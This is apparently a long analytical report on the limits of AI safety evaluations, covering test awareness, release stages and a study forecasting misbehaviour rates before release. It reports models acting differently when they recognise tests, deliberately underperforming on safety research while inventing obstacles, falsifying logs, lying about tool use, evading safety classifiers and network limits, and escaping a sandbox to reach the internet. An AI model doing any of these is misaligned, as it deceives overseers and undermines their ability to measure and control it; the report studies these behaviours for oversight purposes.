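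The direction of the effect may also depend on the model. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks the request has no real consequences. The researchers steered several openly available models towards and away from test awareness. An abstract of the same work, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports that awareness significantly affected safety and that the effect differed between models. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for awareness by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

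### The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2

Most of these studies detect awareness from what a model writes while reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that anyone who monitors only outputs will systematically miss such cases. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that tools for examining a model's internal activity detected an earlier version of Claude Mythos recognising tests and changing its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

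Anthropic used such tools for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with more permissive safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each transcript. A judge then scores evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness to a concrete choice or action.

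cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes the results from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages are not comparable with the 57.0% to 83.7% in OpenAI's study, which counts cases where a model mentioned an evaluation, whether or not this affected what it did.

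cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave even the prevalence of awareness unclear. The more important criticism is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. A score of 6 indicates that awareness shaped a choice, but the choice could have become safer, more harmful or only slightly different.

Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts and finds that awareness shaped a choice in 43%. If awareness never changed whether the model misbehaved, the rate without it would also be 1%. If it prevented misbehaviour in all of the 43%, the rate without it would be 44%. Neither extreme is likely, but readers cannot work out where the true rate lies between them from these percentages alone. The audit would have to include comparable runs with and without awareness. peralice's test made this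 comparison on a small scale, and the difference was 27 percentage points.

Outside reviewers have the same difficulty. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR named this difficulty as its main concern about the alignment assessment in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" for the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

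### A coding score that depends on the purpose of the work

A model can also react to the stated purpose of a task even when it shows no sign of suspecting a test. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did unexpectedly poor work on safety and alignment research. It abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. The researchers then built a coding evaluation with matched tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities.

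Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were about safety and about 16% when they were about capabilities, so it completed nearly 40% fewer items on the safety tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no difference. An evaluator who used only the safety version would have underestimated Astra's coding ability, because the framing alone changed the score.

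The researchers found no evidence that Astra was strategically sabotaging the tasks. A simpler explanation is that the model found them ethically doubtful and put in less effort without openly refusing. Most of the gap remained after the researchers excluded runs in which the model explicitly refused or explicitly decided to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when they excluded every run in which the model's reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since the model might express more doubt about tasks it would have done badly anyway.

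An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. An evaluator might add this instruction to make a test safer without expecting it to affect a coding score.

The problem also occurred in everyday work at OpenAI. In 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI says the true rate of underperformance may be higher, because most of the gap in the experiment came from runs without such an explicit decision.

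### Single prompts, conversations and agent tasks

How much a behaviour evaluation can reveal also depends on its format. The simplest format, grading one reply to one prompt, is cheap and easy to repeat, and it gives good evidence of how a model responds to a blunt request. But many harmful conversations do not start with a blunt request. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating step by step, so a good answer to the first message does not guarantee a good answer to the fifth.

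Longer conversations are riskier even without escalation, simply because they give the model more chances to fail. If the probability of a harmful reply is p for each message and the messages are independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 2% chance of failing on each message, and the messages are independent, its chance of failing at least once is about 10% over five messages and 33% over twenty. Real messages are not independent. A user who escalates skilfully may raise the chance of failure with each message, while a model that has refused once may become more likely to refuse again. A single-prompt score of 2% does not show which of these will happen.

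A conversation can also show whether a refusal was the right response. Anthropic's example is a user who talks about suicide or self-harm. A model that refuses every related question would score well on a test of refusals but fail to support the user or direct them to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

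Someone has to play the user in these tests, and evaluators often use another model. But in the Oxford medical study, simulated patients poorly predicted how real people would do. A simulated attacker may likewise give up too early or miss an approach that a persistent person would find.

In agent tasks, models also take actions, such as running code or changing files. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out that the risks of such systems may not show up in response to a single question. A sequence of actions may be harmful even if each action is harmless. For long tasks, OpenAI therefore recommends asking both whether each action is allowed and what outcome the sequence is working towards.

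OpenAI reached this view after incidents with a long-running model led it to pause the model's internal deployment. It then built new evaluations from the failures it had observed, and found that better performance on them led to safer behaviour in production. This is one of the few available findings that connect a behaviour evaluation with later outcomes. But OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and took other steps to improve the model's alignment, so the safer behaviour does not show how accurate the new tests were on their own. OpenAI concludes that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the mix and length of tasks in real deployment.

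Agent tasks may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models had to tell test transcripts from real ones in a set of 1,000. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on agent tasks, while the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 on chats. Human reviewers also did better on agent tasks, scoring 0.996 compared with 0.81 on chats.

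Those models are now old, and the researchers asked them directly whether each transcript was a test, which a model in the middle of a task might not check. The models also answered "test" too often. Even so, the comparison suggests that the format closest to an agent's real work can contain the most artificial cues.

### Why realism does not last

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists making tests more realistic among the main mitigations. However, OpenAI warns that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. A test that is realistic enough for one generation of models may therefore be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

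Training can also make models reason more about how someone will grade them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied "metagaming", their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the task's scenario. During a stage of o3's training aimed only at improving its capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though it had not trained on alignment tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the broader rise in metagaming, which also occurred in a scenario where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

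Removing examples of evaluation awareness from the training data may not stop that awareness from increasing. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers filtered out such examples before a short training run, but awareness still increased during the run.

Even when awareness seems to disappear, the result can be ambiguous. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or not to write down its thoughts about the grader. The researchers were still working on a way to distinguish these explanations when they published in March 2026. In another test, where the model could falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

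Published descriptions of tests could give later models more clues that they are being tested. Meta's Muse Spark explicitly named the evaluators Apollo and METR in its reasoning, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter information about specific evaluations and oversight methods out of the training text for potentially dangerous models. Cam acknowledges that the case for filtering still relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and is working on experiments to test it.

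Recent models continue the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Of the four Anthropic models that cheema compares, Mythos 5.2 had the highest rate of evaluation awareness.

Models' ability to recognise tests makes it hard to interpret improvement from one generation to the next. Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognise a test and misbehave 10% of the time when they do not. If the older model recognises 30% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 7%. If the newer one recognises 60%, its rate will be 4%. The newer model will look much safer, although the two behave identically when they do not recognise a test.

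Developers are trying to make these tests more realistic. Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Deployment simulation, the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, starts from real past conversations to reduce artificial cues. Realistic details may not be enough to keep models from recognising a test, though. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, in open models, this awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. OpenAI also warns that a model may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses even when the task comes from real use, and recommends continually checking whether test results still match behaviour in deployment.

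## What is tested at each stage from training to public release

Developers usually test several versions of a model before releasing it to the public. The partly trained version, the version staff use and the finished product may differ in their training, filters and available tools. Each test result describes only the version tested, so a decision about another version needs further evidence.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI is less certain how the model will behave, it relies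 mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Later, it relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on system-level controls.

It helps to split external deployment into limited and general release, and to treat the final candidate before release as a stage of its own:

| Stage | Version and safeguards | Who tests or observes it | Claim a good result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Unfinished model in a sandbox, sometimes without safeguards | The developer and a few outside assessors | Training can continue under the present controls |
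| Internal use | Unreleased model with access to company tools, under monitoring | The developer's staff and monitoring systems | The model rarely misbehaves in the work that staff give it |
| Release candidate | Final model, with or without safeguards depending on the test | The developer, government institutes and invited experts | The model can or cannot do the tested tasks, or its safeguards withstood the attacks that testers tried |
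| Limited release | Final model, sometimes with looser safeguards | Vetted customers | The model works acceptably for selected users |
| General release | Final model with the public safeguards | The public, with the developer monitoring | The product performed this way for its users during the period observed |

### Before anyone outside has access

Developers test snapshots of a model during training to catch problems early. Anthropic generally evaluates several, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It bases its final decision about dangerous capabilities on the release candidate and on the trend leading up to it. One of the versions it keeps is "helpful-only", meaning it has no safeguards.

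OpenAI trains its leading models without live internet access, and it tests the sandbox as well as the model. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI kept a few connections open to services such as logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched its software and tightened the network restrictions.

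Outside assessors are also starting to evaluate models at this stage. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use.

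Apollo's ability to support that claim depends on how much of the record it can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

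During internal use, most evidence comes from real work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November account, reports that employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At Anthropic, monitoring caught Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is good evidence about how the model behaves when Anthropic's staff use it, provided that the monitors catch most misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about how the model will behave with the public, because employees bring it different tasks and seldom try to misuse it.

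### From the release candidate to the public

The results in Anthropic's Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot with safeguards included, unless Anthropic specifies otherwise. Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself, and outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes mostly offline evaluations, which take place outside the live product. OpenAI also collected feedback on real use from nearly 200 early-access partners before release.

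Some tests of a release candidate depend heavily on a time limit. In a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, expert teams had 16 hours to work on difficult scenarios. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model, according to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes. No report had yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise supports a claim about what experts can produce with the model in 16 hours, and a team with several months might get further. The participants were also estimating for themselves what they could have done without the model.

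A limited release exposes the model to real users selected by the developer. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms in April 2026, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable as the version for general use, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

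Experience with Mythos's customers can show whether the model is useful to defenders, but not how often the public will try to misuse Fable or how often Fable's safeguards will stop them. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. The strength of that claim depends on how hard people had looked. Only general release exposes the safeguards to everyone who might want to defeat them, and it also lets evaluators check earlier forecasts against actual outcomes.

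### When a result carries over to the next stage

A test result applies to the next stage without further evidence only if the model has the same weights (the numerical values it learned in training), runs with the same prompts, tools and safeguards, and receives similar inputs. The claim about the next stage must also use the same measure as the test.

Further training changes a model's weights, sometimes with large effects on its behaviour. In the log-falsification test described earlier, OpenAI's o3 misbehaved in nearly every run at the end of capability training and almost never at release, so the checkpoint's result would have been a very poor predictor of how the released model behaved.

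Developers face the same difficulty when they use smaller training runs as evidence about larger ones. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The precaution was sensible, but the large run would still produce weights that nobody had tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

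Pooling results from several versions can hide such changes. When Anthropic checked its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging and refusals, it sampled 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). If a quarter of such a sample came from the final snapshot, and only that snapshot misbehaved, a pooled rate of 1% would mean a rate of 4% in the version customers receive.

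A model's test results can change with how it is deployed, even when its weights stay the same. On Anthropic's website claude.ai, the model receives a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) that contains safety guidance. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better there than through the API with no system prompt. Other companies use this interface to build the model into their own software, so they cannot rely on the claude.ai results.

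A model's environment changes even more when it moves from research to internal use. A checkpoint that never leaked data from a sandbox without internet access may have had no way to leak it. That result is therefore weak evidence about what the checkpoint will do once an employee connects it to Slack and the company's code.

Inputs can also differ between tests and real use. In OpenAI's comparison with Codex, the same models respected warnings less often in test cases than in real work. Results can also depend on conversation length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single harmful requests than Opus 5 had, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations, a pattern that could not have been predicted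 from the single-request results.

An accuracy score from one stage is not enough to predict how often a model will make false claims at the next, because accuracy and false claims can both rise. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but also made slightly more false factual claims. This can happen when a newer model declines fewer questions. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an older model answers 60 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, while a newer one answers 66 correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 10. The newer model is more accurate, but its users will read more false statements.

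When a condition is not met, the earlier result may still be useful, but the evaluator has to argue that the difference is too small to matter. OpenAI does this for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. It generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

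### Three successes in ten, then six

A difference between two checkpoints' scores may be due to chance. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished a simulated network exercise, the kind of test that AISI's cyber ranges provide, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. Although the success rate doubled, the model may not have become better at attacking networks.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the checkpoints were in fact equally good. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If the two checkpoints had the same ability, each success was equally likely to fall to either one, and the probability that the early checkpoint got exactly k of them is

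P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C again counts combinations. The gap is three or more when k is at most 3 or at least 6. Adding up these cases gives 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints with nine successes between them would therefore differ by this much more than a third of the time.

Researchers commonly treat a difference as statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05. With 3 successes for the early checkpoint, the later one would have needed 9 out of 10 to meet that standard, because 8 would have given a probability of about 0.07.

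The result does not show that the checkpoints were equally good, either. An approximate 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the evaluators would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Similar improvements on other exercises could also support the claim that the model improved, but these 20 attempts alone do not establish a change between stages.

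The calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, and it does not show what caused a difference between checkpoints. If one checkpoint had a larger computing budget or better tools, those might explain even a significant difference.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so evaluators who want to know its full capability often switch off its filters or use a helpful-only version. In Anthropic's test of influence operations, even the helpful-only version of Opus 5 fell far short of managing a whole campaign by itself, while the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only result is more reassuring because it would still hold if someone bypassed the refusals or stole the weights.

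This gives an upper bound only if the elicitation was also thorough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities as one of the shared elements. This is difficult in practice. The teams in the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to product features and tools, so the same model might have helped them more with better software.

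Testing a helpful-only model gives a poor estimate of public risk. Suppose that the model completes a harmful task in 30% of attempts, and that the public version's safeguards block 98% of requests for such help. If the requests that get through succeed at the same rate, only 0.6% of public attempts will succeed, so the 30% figure would overstate the risk per attempt by a factor of fifty. The 0.6% figure could understate the risk, since people who can defeat the safeguards may also be better at the task, and persistent users can try many times. To estimate the total harm, the evaluator would also need to know how many people will try.

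Anthropic ran its agent tests of Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it applies in production. In those tests, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. This is a good reason to examine the production safeguards closely, but it does not show that the public product is the easiest to misuse.

When anyone can download a model's weights, the results of a test without safeguards are much closer to what a determined member of the public could achieve. The new edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards of such models are relatively easy to remove.

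### Risk before public release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars or toys. A powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. A test after months of internal use comes too late to prevent any of this. METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, but recommends that developers at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

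In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that non-public versions of its models had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*).

A review at the start of internal deployment can also come too late. On 20 September, a model still in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network configuration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. OpenAI now has a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The sandbox and the monitoring therefore need their own tests during training.

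Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally and assesses internal and external use separately. In its August risk report, it judges that misalignment it knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts, is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use. If that is right, much of the testing for misalignment should take place before the stage that system cards mostly cover.

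Outsiders can do little to check whether it does. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on risks from internal use, but according to Transformer, developers can file these reports privately and the law sets no minimum standard for their contents.

### The evaluation gap

The second *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's performance in pre-release tests and its usefulness or risk in the real world. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

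There is strong evidence of a gap between test results and real performance. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed automatic tests, chatbots that named the right condition on their own did not help patients name it, and models ignored warnings more often in a test than in Codex. But these gaps differ greatly in size, and the last is reassuring because the models behaved better in use than in the test, so no single correction would turn a test score into an estimate of real performance.

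The warning about undetected capabilities is harder to confirm. Evaluators have shown that models recognise tests and exploit loopholes, and either behaviour could hide a capability. No one knows how often this happens with dangerous capabilities, because a capability that every test misses goes unnoticed until someone uses it.

The report reviews existing research, so its evidence is only as good as the studies behind it. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and the new *Singapore Consensus* also lists the gap between evaluated and real-world reliability as a research priority. However, the two documents are not independent, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and sits on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*, and Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on both. The agreement between the documents shows that prominent researchers take the problem seriously, but it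 adds no new measurement of the gap.

Anthropic's risk assessments changed after evidence arrived from outside its planned tests. On 24 July 2026, it rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in which models' behavior during cybersecurity evaluations was described. The incidents revealed something the earlier assessment had underweighted, but the move from "very low" to "low" does not indicate by how much.

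## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

The software company in the earlier example predicted in January what share of an agent's repairs its engineers would accept, and could check the prediction in April. An AI developer can likewise predict before release how often a new model will deceive users or produce forbidden content, and then measure how often it does. This is stricter than comparing a test with outcomes that are already known, because nobody can adjust the prediction to fit the result.

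OpenAI researchers Marcus Williams, Hannah Sheahan and colleagues tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and cuts each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
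4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the instructions that a grading model will use for each kind, and measures how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

If r(X → Y) is the rate of a misbehaviour when model X continues conversations that users had with model Y, and r(X) is the rate after X's release, the forecast is simply

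r(X) ≈ r(X → Y)

This assumes that users will bring similar conversations to the new model and that the simulated environment works like the real one.

The researchers judge the forecasts by three standards. Coverage means the list contained every important kind of misbehaviour that appeared after release. Direction means the forecasts correctly predicted whether each kind would become more or less common. Calibration, the hardest standard to meet, means the forecast rates were close to the real ones.

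### The design, and a test of coverage

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern the model misleading the user, for example by claiming to have finished work it has not done.

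The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts and three hypotheses, filing them publicly in advance. The first two hypotheses were that deployment simulation would predict rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, and better than OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

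The results were consistent with the third hypothesis, which concerns coverage. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times. If so, it would very probably have caught a new kind that occurred 2.86 times per 100,000 replies, because a sample of this size would have contained about 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten would have been only about 0.5%.

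The evidence for that assumption is one case from GPT-5.1, which introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. In hindsight, an audit of a simulated deployment would have found this before release. The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. GPT-5.4 provided no further evidence because there was nothing new to find.

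### Getting the direction right

The Challenging Prompts tests cover nine categories of forbidden content, so the three model changes gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all tracked categories, including those the Challenging Prompts do not cover, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

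The method can correctly predict the direction of a change even when its rates are wrong, because the researchers compare one simulated rate with another. For example, the simulated rate of harassment per 100,000 replies was too low for both GPT-5 (27.5, against a real rate of 32.0) and GPT-5.1 (38.6, against 70.4), but it correctly showed an increase.

The gap between 92% and 54% amounts to five comparisons, three of which concern extremism. No model produced extremist content in response to the Challenging Prompts, so those tests predicted no change in all three, and the researchers counted these predictions as wrong. This is a weakness, since a test that every model passes cannot show which model is worse. But without the extremism comparisons, the Challenging Prompts would have been right in 7 out of 10, against 9 out of 10 for the other method.

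A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by 1.5-fold. When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of the 27 comparisons, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release forecast before the outcome was known, each method got seven of nine directions right. The advantage of deployment simulation is therefore clearest for large changes, and most of the evidence for it is retrospective.

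### Calibration, and the failure to beat "no change"

To measure calibration, the researchers mainly use the symmetric multiplicative error. For a forecast rate r₁ and a real rate r₂, it is

max(r₁ / r₂, r₂ / r₁)

The error is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of half or double the real rate has an error of 2. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers replace a rate of K cases in N replies with (K + ½) / (N + 1). *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the study, gives a median error of 1.5.

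Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between the forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this reflects lasting differences between categories, because any set of forecasts that gets those differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For example, GPT-5.4 made up facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and mentioned being in an evaluation in about 2.

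Reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, predicts GPT-5.4's rates almost as well as deployment simulation does. Calculated from the paper's published rates, the correlation is about 0.87 for reusing the old rates and 0.88 for deployment simulation, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

The first hypothesis tested this comparison formally, and the results did not support it. For each category, the researchers scored a forecast p against the K cases they observed in N replies as

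−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where a lower score is better. Deployment simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of "no change". The p-value was 0.6567. If neither method had an advantage, a result at least this favourable to deployment simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

A few categories largely determined this result, as these examples show (rates are per 100,000 replies):

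| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

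Deployment simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which was almost exactly right and is a warning a developer would want before release. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common. These two categories had the largest effects on the average score, in opposite directions. Excluding fabricated facts would have given deployment simulation the better average of the two methods, while excluding lying about tools would have made its average much worse. The test therefore does not show that either method is better overall.

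Deployment simulation beat a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Some of this difference is built into the comparison, because the categories that changed most are the ones where "no change" was most wrong.

Selecting categories by their forecasts is more useful, because a developer has those before release. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold. The real rate then moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was lower than GPT-5.2's rate but the real rate went up, so a developer who relied on the forecasts would have been falsely reassured. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and this comparison is harder on the method than the researchers'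 own because it compares a simulated rate with a real one.

### An update after release

The study presents forecasts made before release, but its main results for GPT-5.4 come from forecasts revised afterwards, which OpenAI did not have when it released the model. The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They say nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to the outcomes.

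After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also corrected two mistakes. One was an error in the calculation for the Challenging Prompts. The other was a figure of 74 for GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which should have been 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured deployment simulation. The paper reports the results at each stage:

| Version of the forecasts | Better than "no change" | Better than Challenging Prompts |
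|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after the update | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts made before release failed both tests at the usual standard of 0.05. The final version narrowly passes the second test, but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

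The second test also uses a fairly weak baseline. The Challenging Prompts measure how often a model fails on difficult prompts, so the researchers had to convert those failure rates into rates for ordinary use. They did this by fitting a separate line for each category to data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4.

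The paper reports these failures and corrections. OpenAI's announcement describes the method as substantially better than the alternatives for categories with large changes, but does not mention that the method failed to beat "no change" overall.

### A forecast of 1.7 and an outcome of 35.2

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a drop to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

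To find out why forecasts go wrong, the researchers separated two sources of error. One is a shift in conversations, since people may have used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2. The other is a poor copy of the production environment, in which the model's tools or settings differ from those in the real product. The separation requires one more simulation, in which GPT-5.4 continues conversations from its own period of use. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

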